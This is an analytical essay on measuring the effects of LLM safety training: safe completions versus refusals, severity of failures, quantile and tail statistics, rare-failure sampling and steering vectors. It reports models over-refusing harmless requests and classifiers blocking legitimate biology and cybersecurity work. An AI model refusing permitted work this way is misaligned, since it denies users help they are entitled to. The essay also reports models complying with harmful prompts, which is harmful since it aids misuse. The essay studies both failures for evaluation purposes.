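In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer but barely changed the safety of responses to benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. We would expect the controlled result from the pyrotechnics example, since dual-use prompts are the ones a refusal-trained model tends to answer.

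In the controlled pair, the average helpfulness of safe outputs rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point for malicious prompts. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice that doesn't address the task scores 2, and concrete alternatives or a partial answer score 3. Adding safety advice to every bare refusal would raise the average by at most one point, so the larger rise for malicious prompts means that some outputs offered alternatives or part of an answer, assuming the set of safe outputs stayed roughly the same.

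### Whether the failures became milder

Yuan and colleagues also argue that when safe-completion models produce unsafe outputs, those outputs are less harmful. They had a reasoning model grade the harm of each unsafe output as negligible, low, moderate or high, without showing it OpenAI's policy. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe outputs were more often graded negligible or low. The clearest figures come from 620 prompts related to biological risk, where 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe outputs were graded moderate or high (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's.

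These percentages have a different denominator for each model, which raises the selection problem again. An intervention can lower the average severity of failures just by adding mild ones. Suppose a refusal-trained model produces 100 unsafe outputs, 40 of them severe. If new training turns 50 refusals into answers that slightly overstep the policy and changes nothing else, the model will produce 150 unsafe outputs, 40 of them severe. The severe share falls from 40% to 27% even though the model is less safe.

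Added mild failures can't explain the result on the biology prompts, because they would have left the share of all outputs that were severe unchanged. GPT-5 Thinking had fewer unsafe outputs than o3, and a smaller share of those were moderately or highly harmful (14.7% against 42.7%). The share of all its outputs that were moderately or highly harmful must therefore have been lower than o3's by at least 1 − 14.7/42.7, or about 66%. For the main test set, the paper's appendix repeats the severity chart with all outputs in the denominator, and the shift from more severe grades to milder ones remains.

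Severe outputs therefore became rarer, but we can't tell from the totals whether outputs that would have been severe became mild or safe. Suppose o3 gave 100 unsafe outputs, 43 of them severe, and GPT-5 Thinking gave 50, seven of them severe. These totals would result if 36 severe outputs and 14 mild ones became safe. They would also result if 36 severe outputs became mild and 50 mild ones became safe. The difference matters for a request that gets past the training, because only in the second case has the training made the response to such a request less dangerous.

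The controlled pair gives better evidence of softening, though not for every kind of prompt. The shift from high to low severity was most visible on malicious prompts, where the two models had similar shares of unsafe outputs. If the number of failures stays the same while severe ones become rarer, the number of mild ones must rise. Some of the additional mild failures may replace severe ones, and others may replace refusals. There is a sign that some replaced refusals, because the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behavior. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably of low severity.

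The four outputs per prompt would allow a more direct test. A researcher could select the prompts to which the refusal-trained model gave a severe answer all four times, and read what the other model wrote in response to them. The severe failures disappeared if it mostly refused or gave general guidance, and became less severe if it mostly gave mildly unsafe answers.

Human ratings support the main result on a smaller scale. OpenAI had three to five reviewers judge each pair of outputs for 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. The reviewers didn't know which model wrote which output and didn't see OpenAI's policy. They rated each output's safety from 0 to 3, with 2 and 3 counting as safe, and chose the more helpful output or called a tie.

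| | Controlled, refusal | Controlled, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Mean safety rating (0–3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The share of outputs with the lowest rating fell by 33% in the controlled pair and by 50% in the production pair. Both shares are calculated over all outputs, so a change in the set of failures can't explain the drops. The table shows that the average rating changed little. Between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, it rose by only 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 3, although the share of clearly unsafe outputs halved.

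The same figures show roughly how much milder the failures were. In the controlled pair, outputs rated 0 or 1 fell from 13% to 10%, a drop of about 23%, while outputs rated 0 fell by 33%. The share of failures rated 0 therefore fell by only about 13%. In the production pair, that share fell by about 25%. On illicit topics in general, the reviewers saw fewer and somewhat milder failures, but the difference in severity was far smaller than the threefold difference the automated grader found on biology prompts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers rated different prompts on a different scale.

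### Over-refusal in 21 models

Before safe completions, many developers treated a high refusal rate as a sign of safety. The broadest test of that assumption so far is an audit that Hasan and Biswas published in May 2026. Across 21 models, they found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between over-refusal and harmful compliance on OR-Bench, a benchmark of about 80,000 harmless prompts that look risky and 655 toxic prompts.

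Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts, or about 8,900, including a request for help setting up a debate website focused on free speech. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80%, or about 640. Llama-3-8B complied harmfully with roughly two of the 655 toxic prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B with one, so Llama's additional 8,300 refusals came with no visible gain in safety. Two larger Qwen models never complied harmfully on this benchmark and refused under 0.4% of the harmless prompts.

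At the other end, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 29.71% of toxic ones. It wrote a structured list of benefits when asked why pregnant women should let their partners decide for them. Airavata did badly on both measures, as the first section described.

But the near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, whose over-refusal rate is almost four times the next highest and whose harmful compliance is also above average. Recalculating without Airavata from the rates that Hasan and Biswas list gives a correlation of about −0.4, meaning that the other models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to comply with fewer harmful ones. With so few models, chance could produce a correlation of that size, and even if the correlation is real, it would account for only about 15% of the variation in harmful compliance.

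Measurement error may also hide part of the relationship, because random error in either measure pulls the correlation toward zero. Two judge models agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.356), mostly because they treated partial disclaimers and indirect help differently. Hasan and Biswas's conclusion that the two failures are effectively independent therefore seems too strong. A safer conclusion is that a developer can't infer one from the other.

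The audit undermines the use of a general refusal rate, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts. The correlation also does not concern refusals of harmful requests. A model that refuses 95% of toxic prompts can comply harmfully with at most 5% of them, however it responds to harmless ones.

A single model's over-refusal rate depends on the test. Airavata refused 1.56% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 40.70% of those in OR-Bench. XSTest pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that look similar. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page now marks the 450-prompt set as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models well. XSTest's prompts mostly test reactions to single words. When asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, Llama-2 replied that it couldn't help harm any living being, "including a Python process".

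Over-refusal can change a lot within one family of models while the safety score barely changes. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of machine-written hate speech and harmless statements about the same groups, over-refusal rose from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 17.08% in Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful compliance in the three models was 0.03%, 0.05% and 0.11%, respectively. When a model already handles more than 99.8% of toxic prompts safely, more refusals can barely improve its safety, but they can still make it less useful.

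### The cost in recent models

Some developers have openly accepted that their safety measures will block some legitimate requests. Anthropic reported that in tests of cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more legitimate ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin because of the model's hacking ability, and said that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. The result is much the same for a user with a legitimate request, but those classifiers are separate systems that screen requests, so the blocked uses are weak evidence of how the model's own training affected it.

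Refusals can affect some groups of users much more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI found Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all questions in biology and cybersecurity. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks, with science questions flagged as biology or cybersecurity. An average refusal rate over all topics would understate how much these safeguards block for a biologist.

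A better safety score doesn't always come with more refusals of legitimate requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was also more helpful on legitimate ones. Developers could not have achieved both by adding refusals indiscriminately, as in case B. These results still don't show how harmful the remaining failures are, because a safe completion rate counts minor and dangerous violations equally.

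### Reporting severity alongside refusals

The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a pass-or-fail test of sexually exploitative content. Researchers read the outputs and judged that they broke the policy but were of low severity. From the score alone, the decline would have looked more serious. That judgment comes from a manual review of one category, however. The model also did significantly worse on threatening hate speech, and the card reports no similar finding about severity there.

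*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight releases of models that accept images as well as text, and plots the harm ratings of their responses with stock refusals as a separate group. Claude models had the lowest-risk profile partly because they refused most often and the scale put refusals in its least harmful category. Newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more, so average harm ratings alone would not have compared old and new versions fairly.

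Separating refusals from other non-harmful answers matters most for weaker models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, all from four small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. In larger and commercial models, refusals made up most of the non-harmful answers in every language.

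A small model can therefore seem safe in Hindi because it writes poor Hindi. If a developer improved its Hindi, the safety score could fall even though the safety training had not changed. Counting every output the judge labelled harmless as a refusal would hide that risk, and so would a hurdle model that puts all of those outputs in a single degenerate mode.

### When a request is plainly harmful

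Refusal is still a reasonable response to someone who openly asks for help with a violent crime. According to OpenAI's summary of *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, refusal training can work quite well on obviously harmful prompts. Safe-completion training keeps refusals for these prompts. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model is supposed to decline even when the information requested is general enough to be allowed in another context. Such refusals do little harm, because hardly anyone with a legitimate purpose would make the request that way.

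Refusals are also easier to check than partial answers. The two judges in the audit by Hasan and Biswas nearly always agreed on which harmless prompts a model had refused, but they often disagreed about answers that mixed warnings with help. A developer who trains a model to give partial answers has to trust a grader to notice when one contains too much help, whereas a bare refusal contains none. On plainly harmful requests, being able to check the output reliably may matter more than the safety advice that a refusal leaves out.

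The slight decline on malicious illicit prompts in OpenAI's controlled pair is evidence for this view, but how much it matters depends on how severe the failures are. Suppose a refusal-trained model fails on 1% of such requests, always severely, and a safe-completion model fails on 2%, with a quarter of its failures severe. The second model fails twice as often but gives half as many severe answers (0.5% against 1%). A pass-or-fail score would still rank the first model higher. If more than half of the second model's failures were severe, the first model would be safer by both measures.

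## Comparing scores rank by rank, including the worst outputs

An intervention can make severe failures rarer while hardly changing the typical answer, so a developer who cares about both needs more than one number. One option is to sort each model's scores from lowest to highest and compare the scores at the same rank. This comparison covers the whole distribution, including the lowest scores, and unlike the split into refusals and ordinary outputs, it doesn't depend on a refusal detector.

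### The quantile effect

The quantile Q(t) is the lowest score such that at least a share t of outputs score that much or less. With 1,000 outputs, Q(0.1) is the score in 100th place from the bottom, which is the 10th percentile, and Q(0.5) is the median. With the same subscripts as before, the quantile effect is

effect at rank t = Q₁(t) − Q₀(t)

The developer plots rank, from 0 to 100%, on the horizontal axis and the effect on the vertical axis. Where the line is above zero, the changed model has the higher score at that rank. The average height of the line equals the change in the mean, which is 9 in cases A, B and C. A second, horizontal line at 9 shows where the effect differs from the average.

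The baseline scores are spread evenly from 30 to 80, so Q₀(t) = 30 + 50t. In case A every quantile is 9 points higher, and the plot is a flat line at 9.

In case B, the 800 remaining answers still score from 30 to 80, but they now fill only the lowest 80% of ranks, so over those ranks Q₁(t) = 30 + 62.5t and the effect is 12.5t. The effect rises from 0 to 10, jumps to 30 at the 80th percentile, where the refusals begin, and then falls to 20 because the baseline scores keep rising while the refusals stay at 100.

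In case C the remaining answers start at 36.75 instead of 30, so Q₁(t) = 36.75 + 50t. The effect is a constant 6.75 up to about the 86th percentile, where it jumps to almost 27.

| Case | 10th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | +9 | +9 | +9 |
| B | +1.25 | +6.25 | +9.4 | +25 |
| C | +6.75 | +6.75 | +6.75 | +25 |

The jump near the top is a reliable sign that many outputs now share one high score, but the rest of the plot is much easier to misread. In case C, the line is flat over six sevenths of the ranks. This looks like a general improvement of nearly seven points, although 86.5% of outputs did not change. In case B, the median rises by more than six points, although the answers the model still gives are no better.

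### Ranks are not outputs

The quantile effect compares the score at a given rank before the intervention with the score at the same rank afterwards. In case C, the median output at baseline is in 500th place, counting from the lowest score, and scores 55. The intervention moves 135 outputs from the bottom of the list to the top, so every other output drops 135 places. The old median output still scores 55 but is now in 365th place, and the output now in 500th place scored 61.75 both before and after the intervention.

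We can read the quantile effect as the effect on individual outputs only if the intervention preserves ranks, meaning it keeps the outputs in the same order. Refusals that replace the worst answers and get the best score violate this condition, because they move those outputs from the bottom of the order to the top. A flat line doesn't prove that ranks were preserved. The alternative version of case A, where 180 outputs rise by 50 points and the other 820 don't change, produces the same flat line at 9.

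If the effect is negative at some rank, some outputs must have got worse, whatever the developer assumes about ranks and however they pair the outputs. This is because every quantile would have stayed the same or risen if every output had kept or raised its score.

This is useful for the earlier example, in which a random fifth of outputs become refusals and the other answers get worse. If each of those other answers loses 5 points, the mean still rises by 5, but the quantile effect is 12.5t − 5, which is negative below the 40th percentile. The plot therefore shows damage that the mean does not. Damage won't always be visible in the plot, because if enough of the worst answers become refusals, every quantile could rise while the remaining answers get worse.

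### A welfare reform with an average effect of $14

Economists have faced the same problem when evaluating social policy. *What Mean Impacts Miss* (Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes, 2006) reanalysed a randomised trial of Jobs First, a welfare reform in Connecticut. The trial assigned 4,803 welfare cases to either the new rules or the old ones. Under the new rules, women could earn up to the poverty line without losing any benefits, but the benefits ended after 21 months without an exemption or extension.

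Standard economic theory predicted that the reform would have opposite effects on different women. Some women without jobs would start working. Others, who earned slightly too much to qualify, would cut their hours to get the benefits. Women who reached the time limit would lose their payments, and some could not make up the loss through work.

In the period after the time limit began to take effect, average income was only $14 a quarter higher under the new rules, on a base of $2,733. The quantile effects were zero for the lowest 18 percentiles, negative for the next 24, with losses of up to $300, and mostly positive in the upper half, with gains of up to $300. The largest loss was statistically significant (p = 0.022). So the reform made some women poorer and others richer, which could not be seen from the average. Bitler and colleagues did not say which women lost income, because the reform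 could have changed how the women ranked by income.

Their results for welfare payments and food stamps match cases B and C even more closely. After the time limit, these payments were lower at every percentile from the 48th to the 96th, and at least $300 lower from the 64th to the 76th, mostly because a smaller share of women received any cash assistance. When Bitler and colleagues looked only at the quarters in which a woman did receive cash, nearly all the effects on the amount were positive. This comparison is subject to selection after treatment, so it doesn't prove that continuing recipients gained. But the results together show how a change in the number of outcomes at one extreme can look like a change across half the distribution.

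### Running both models on the same prompts

Researchers could observe each woman in the trial under only one set of rules, but a developer can give both models the same prompts, sample each prompt several times, and draw a separate plot for each prompt or group of similar prompts.

The developer can plot the effect separately for each of the five groups of prompts from the discussion of trimming, which each cover ten points of the baseline scale. In case A, the effect is 9 in every group. In case B, each group loses a fifth of its answers to refusals, and the effect below the 80th percentile is 2.5t, so it never exceeds 2 points, whereas it reached 10 in the pooled plot. In case C, four of the five plots are flat at zero and the lowest group accounts for the whole change, so the apparent general shift of 6.75 points in the pooled plot disappears.

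Outputs can still swap ranks within a group or among repeated samples of one prompt, but if a prompt's scores are close together, these swaps can't create much of an effect. Separate plots would also show whether an intervention raises scores on some prompts and lowers them on others, as steering can.

Group averages are a poor substitute for these plots. In case C, the average of the lowest group rises by 45 points, although 65 of its 200 outputs do not change. Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes tested the use of group averages on the Connecticut data in a follow-up paper. They simulated what women would have earned if the reform had affected every woman in a subgroup equally, and the simulation reproduced the actual quantile effects poorly.

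### Ties on coarse scales

When a judge gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, hundreds of outputs share each value, so the quantile effect is zero at most ranks and jumps by a full point or more at the others. Similarly, about half of the earnings figures in the first seven quarters of the welfare data were zero under both sets of rules, so the quantile effects below the median were almost all zero.

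Ties can hide a change that matters. Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes*, give the example of an update that halves the share of outputs with the lowest rating, from 20% to 10%, while the median stays at 3. The quantile effect at the median is zero. They recommend fixing the rating instead of the rank, and comparing the share of outputs at or below it:

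effect at rating y = F₁(y) − F₀(y)

Here F(y) is the share of outputs rated y or lower. In the example, the effect at a rating of 1 is −10 percentage points. The calculation uses only the order of the ratings, so the sizes of the steps between them don't matter. Like the quantile effect, it compares two distributions and doesn't measure effects on individual outputs.

The same method works on finer scales, as in the earlier count of outputs scoring below 40, and is often easier to explain than quantile effects. But with several cut-offs to choose from, a developer could report only the most flattering one. Hirata and colleagues therefore calculate error bands that hold for all the cut-offs at once. In their simulation with a five-point scale, these bands were on average 26% wider than separate intervals, which seems acceptable.

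Human ratings of this kind are expensive, and small samples of them support few firm conclusions. Hirata and colleagues compared two models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, on 695 prompts. A judge model scored every answer, and people rated 200 of them. The statistical method used the judge's scores to predict the missing human ratings and the 200 actual ratings to correct those predictions. The estimated effects of switching to Mixtral at the four cut-offs were +2.5, +1.2, −5.8 and −5.2 percentage points, with standard errors between 4.2 and 6.8. Every estimate was smaller in magnitude than its standard error, so we can't tell from these data whether the larger model gave fewer poor answers.

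### The average of the worst tenth

Some safety researchers already report scores at several ranks. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each response to 700 harmful prompts is harmful. Its main measure is the share of responses with a probability above 0.4, but it also reports seven percentiles, from the 10th to the 99th. If a response's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.45, that share stays the same, but the upper percentiles can fall. A few responses can change the 99th percentile substantially, because only about seven of the 700 lie above it.

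A single percentile also ignores how bad the outputs beyond it are. The average of the worst 10% takes all of them into account. In finance it goes by the names of tail value at risk and conditional value at risk. The developer takes the 100 lowest of 1,000 scores and averages them, with these results:

| | Baseline | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the worst 10% | 32.5 | 41.5 | 33.1 | 39.25 |
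| Mean of the worst 50% | 42.5 | 51.5 | 45.6 | 49.25 |
| Mean of all outputs | 55 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

In case B, refusals replace a fifth of the worst answers, and slightly better answers take their places in the bottom 100. This raises the average of the bottom 100 by only 0.6 points. In case C, all of the old bottom 100 are gone, and the new bottom 100 average almost seven points higher. So the intervention made the worst outputs in case C less bad, even though it improved none of the remaining answers. The plot of quantile effects was accurate for the bottom of the distribution, although it was misleading about the typical answer.

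The two rules of stochastic dominance extend this comparison to every rank. One distribution has first-order dominance over another if its score is at least as high at every rank. It has second-order dominance if the average score of its worst outputs is at least as high, whether "worst" means the lowest 1%, all of the outputs, or any share in between. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but not the reverse.

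All three interventions first-order dominate the baseline, since none of them lowers the score at any quantile. None of the three first-order dominates another. For example, case C scores higher than case B below the 54th percentile and lower just above it. Second-order dominance ranks A first, C second and B last, if we ignore the rounding in case C. Anyone who prefers higher scores and is averse to risk would rank them in that order, even though their means are the same. This ranking is based only on safety scores, so it leaves out the drawbacks of the refusals for users.

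Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues used these rules to evaluate language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023). They tested 12 models on 5,000 examples and combined eight automatic measures of instruction following into one score per output. The mean win rate, a common ranking method, ranked Flan-T5 sixth. Both kinds of dominance ranked it near the bottom, and its worst outputs had lower average scores than those of any other model.

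The mean win rate is a weak baseline, however, because it counts how often one model beats another and ignores the margin. A model that usually wins narrowly and sometimes fails badly will score well on it. An ordinary mean would have reflected some of those failures, so the Flan-T5 result doesn't show how much examining the worst outputs reveals beyond an average score. In a second test, on toxic language, Nitsure and colleagues found that first-order and second-order dominance gave five models nearly the same ranking.

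Strict dominance is also hard to establish from a sample, because a chance reversal at one rank is enough to break it. Nitsure and colleagues instead measured how large the violations of dominance were relative to the total difference between two distributions, and tested which model had smaller violations.

### Fitting a curve to the worst outputs

Two models can have the same average over their worst 10% and still differ in how far the very worst outputs go. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and market crashes, has a standard tool for this. The researcher turns the scores round so that higher means worse, picks a high threshold, and looks only at how far each output exceeds it. For a high enough threshold, these excesses nearly always follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The share of them that are no larger than y is

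G(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how quickly large ones become rare. With ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential curve, 1 − e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive the tail is heavy, and if it is negative the excesses have a maximum size. About one excess in 22,000 is larger than 10σ when ξ = 0, compared with one in 36 when ξ = 0.5.

The shape of the tail is separate from its level. In our cases, the bad end of the distribution is always a flat block with a sharp edge, which corresponds to ξ = −1. The baseline and all three interventions therefore have the same tail shape, and a developer who looked only at ξ would miss that the averages of their worst tenths range from 32.5 to 41.5.

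In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested whether the shape of the tail adds anything to the simpler measures by looking for pairs of models that matched in mean toxicity and in the average of the worst 10% but differed in shape. Four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters each wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 prompts, and a classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. Zhou fixed the sample size, the tolerances and the rules for a positive result before the main runs.

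Three apparent findings turned out to be false. The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts that compared a model with a copy whose input had random noise added. The noise seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, but each estimate depended on only the 100 outputs beyond the 95th-percentile threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916. The pilot's curve had passed a standard test of fit, so the test did not reveal the problem.

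The scale's ceiling caused the next false finding. Detoxify's probabilities can't exceed 1, and a wide range of toxic texts score just below it. The curve fitted to these probabilities seemed to show very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. At a higher threshold, the estimate for one model, Mistral-Nemo, fell to −1.01. Zhou then converted each probability s to its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), which have no ceiling. The curve now fitted all four models at the highest threshold, with ξ between −0.18 and 0, which means fairly light tails.

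Zhou also tried five thresholds. At the 97th percentile, the shape estimates for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, and their error intervals did not overlap. The difference did not meet the criteria at any of the other four thresholds, and Qwen's estimate varied by more than 0.139 from one threshold to the next. A researcher who tested only the 97th percentile could have published the difference in good faith.

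No pair of models passed all the tests. This is only weak evidence that shape never matters, because only one of the six pairs was similar enough in mean and worst-tenth average to count. Its difference in shape was 0.095, just under Zhou's minimum of 0.10, and the procedure would detect a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. The curve didn't fit at all when the same texts were scored a second way, by how improbable they were under another model.

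The practical objection to shape estimates is that they need many prompts. Zhou calculates that, for two models with light tails, detecting a difference of 0.20 in ξ takes at least 393 outputs beyond the threshold from each model, or about 7,900 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile. A difference of 0.10 takes about 31,400 prompts, and 0.05 takes 125,600. Most safety evaluations are far smaller, so the average of the worst tenth is the better choice for them. Zhou also recommends it when the shape adds nothing.

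### How many samples rare failures need

Some failures are so rare that they barely affect even the worst tenth. If a model fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in N outputs is Np, so a test with 1,000 outputs will probably contain no example of a failure that occurs once in 10,000. A developer who wants to know whether an intervention reduced such failures needs far more outputs than one who only wants to see an example:

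| Failure rate at baseline | Outputs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Outputs per model to detect a halving of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 430 |
| 1% | 300 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 470,000 |

The last column assumes independent outputs, an 80% chance of detecting the change and the usual 5% significance level. The first of the two counts can also be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate. If 300 outputs contain no failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

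In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues showed how much a small sample can miss. They gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with greedy decoding. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

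One harmful answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count toward the 74%, so the figure doesn't show that the model is unsafe on most of these requests in ordinary use. It is also a poor way to judge an intervention. If training halves the failure rate on a request from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 samples falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%. The failure rate itself is more informative, but even 10,000 samples give only a rough estimate of it. Ten failures in 10,000 are compatible with any rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand.

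Several methods need fewer samples because they first make failures more common. Angell and colleagues steered a copy of the model toward harmful answers and sampled from the copy. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the copy counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right rate on average. With it, they matched the results of plain sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the copy has to fail in the same ways as the original.

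Pernice and Aranguri blended a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. They measured how often different blends complied with a harmful request, starting with those that complied often, and extended the trend to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell in a nearly straight line as the share of the original model grew. They tested the method on requests that had produced no harmful answer in 100 samples. Some of these requests did produce one within 100,000 samples, and the method distinguished them from the rest as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples. They note that the straight line is an observation about their setting and may not hold elsewhere. This is a concern when comparing a model before and after training, because the training could bend the line.

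If the failure has degrees of severity, the search can also proceed in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) keep the prompts with the most severe outputs, generate similar prompts, and keep the most severe again. They then multiply the shares kept at each stage to estimate how rare the final outputs are. If each stage keeps a tenth, three stages reach the worst thousandth. They applied this to very long outputs and to degenerate repetition, measured by the share of distinct word sequences, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so they present the probabilities as a standard for comparing models, not as forecasts of how often users will see the behavior.

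In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, transform these probabilities, and fit a straight line to the ten highest. They extend the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. This assumes an exponential tail, equivalent to fixing ξ at zero, so it avoids the shape estimates that Zhou found unstable. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to warn a developer before release, but far too imprecise to show that an intervention halved the risk. Jones and colleagues also assume that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts.

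An ordinary evaluation is large enough to measure changes in the worst tenth of outputs. With 1,000 independent outputs from each model, the standard error of the change in the worst-tenth average is about 0.4 points. The rises of 9 points in case A and 6.75 in case C are far larger than this, but the rise of 0.6 in case B could easily be chance. From the scores alone, the developer can report that the worst outputs became safer in A and C, and that there is no clear sign of it in B. The report would be correct in case C even though no remaining answer changed, because it describes only the outputs users receive, not how they came to receive them.

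## Steering vectors, reversed effects and broken text

A developer can switch a steering vector on and off without retraining the model, and can run the same prompt at several steering strengths. Researchers who did this found that a vector that works on average has the opposite of its intended effect on some prompts. They also found that strong steering can leave a model unable to write a meaningful reply, which would look like an improvement in a test that only counts harmful answers.

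### How to build a steering vector

The usual method needs pairs of examples that differ in the behavior the developer wants to change. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behavior (y₊) and one that doesn't (y₋). The model reads a question x followed by each answer in turn. At one chosen layer, which is one of the stages in which the model processes text, the researcher records the activations a(x, y) at the answer token. These are a list of several thousand numbers. The steering vector is the average difference:

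v = average over examples of [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

Whatever the two versions have in common, such as the topic of the question, cancels out in the subtraction. Averaging over many examples should also remove most of the differences that have nothing to do with the behavior. To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at the same layer:

a′ = a + λv

Here λ is the steering strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behavior. The effect of a given λ depends on the length of the vector and on how many layers the developer changes, so a strength of 3 in one study can be weaker than a strength of 1 in another.

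### Averages that hide reversed effects

Tan and colleagues tested vectors for 40 behaviors on two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. Before a model picks a token, it computes a score called a logit for every token it could write next. The researchers measured how strongly the model leaned toward the option that shows the behavior:

m = logit of the desired option − logit of the other option

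They computed m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line for each question. A positive slope means the vector pushes the model the intended way on that question. For the behaviors that were easiest to steer, most slopes clustered around a positive value but varied widely. For harder behaviors, the slopes often formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on nearly half of the questions.

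Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama-2-7b with 36 behaviors and seven ways of writing the training prompts. The average effect was positive for all seven. But steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviors. If the effects roughly follow a bell curve, having a third of them below zero means the average is only about 0.43 standard deviations above zero, compared with about 1.9 when 3% are below zero.

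A model computes its logits without random sampling, so each question has one value of m with steering and one without. These reversals are therefore real effects on individual prompts and don't depend on how sampled outputs are paired. An analysis that only compares the two sets of scores could miss them, because there are no degenerate answers for a hurdle model to separate and the quantile effect can be positive at every rank. For example, if three questions with values of 0, 1 and 2 move to 4, 3 and 1.5, the sorted values rise from 0, 1, 2 to 1.5, 3, 4, even though the third question's value fell.

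The researchers only compared the logits of two fixed answers, so these reversals are not broken text. A reversal may not even change the model's answer. If m falls from 3 to 2.5, the probability of the desired option relative to the other falls from 95% to 92%, and the model will still usually choose it.

Some reversals also come from the format of the test. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned the labels A and B to the desired answers so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. The models were still easier to steer when the desired answer had a particular label, which was B for a dataset about accepting correction and A for one about self-awareness. In some datasets the labels explained much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained. Free-form answers have no such labels, so we can't infer from these studies how often steering has the wrong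 effect in ordinary conversations.

A vector can also work less well when the prompt changes. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, vectors built without these instructions usually still worked, but less well on average. They worked best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a problem for safety, because developers most need steering where the model behaves unusually.

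### Predicting which vectors will work

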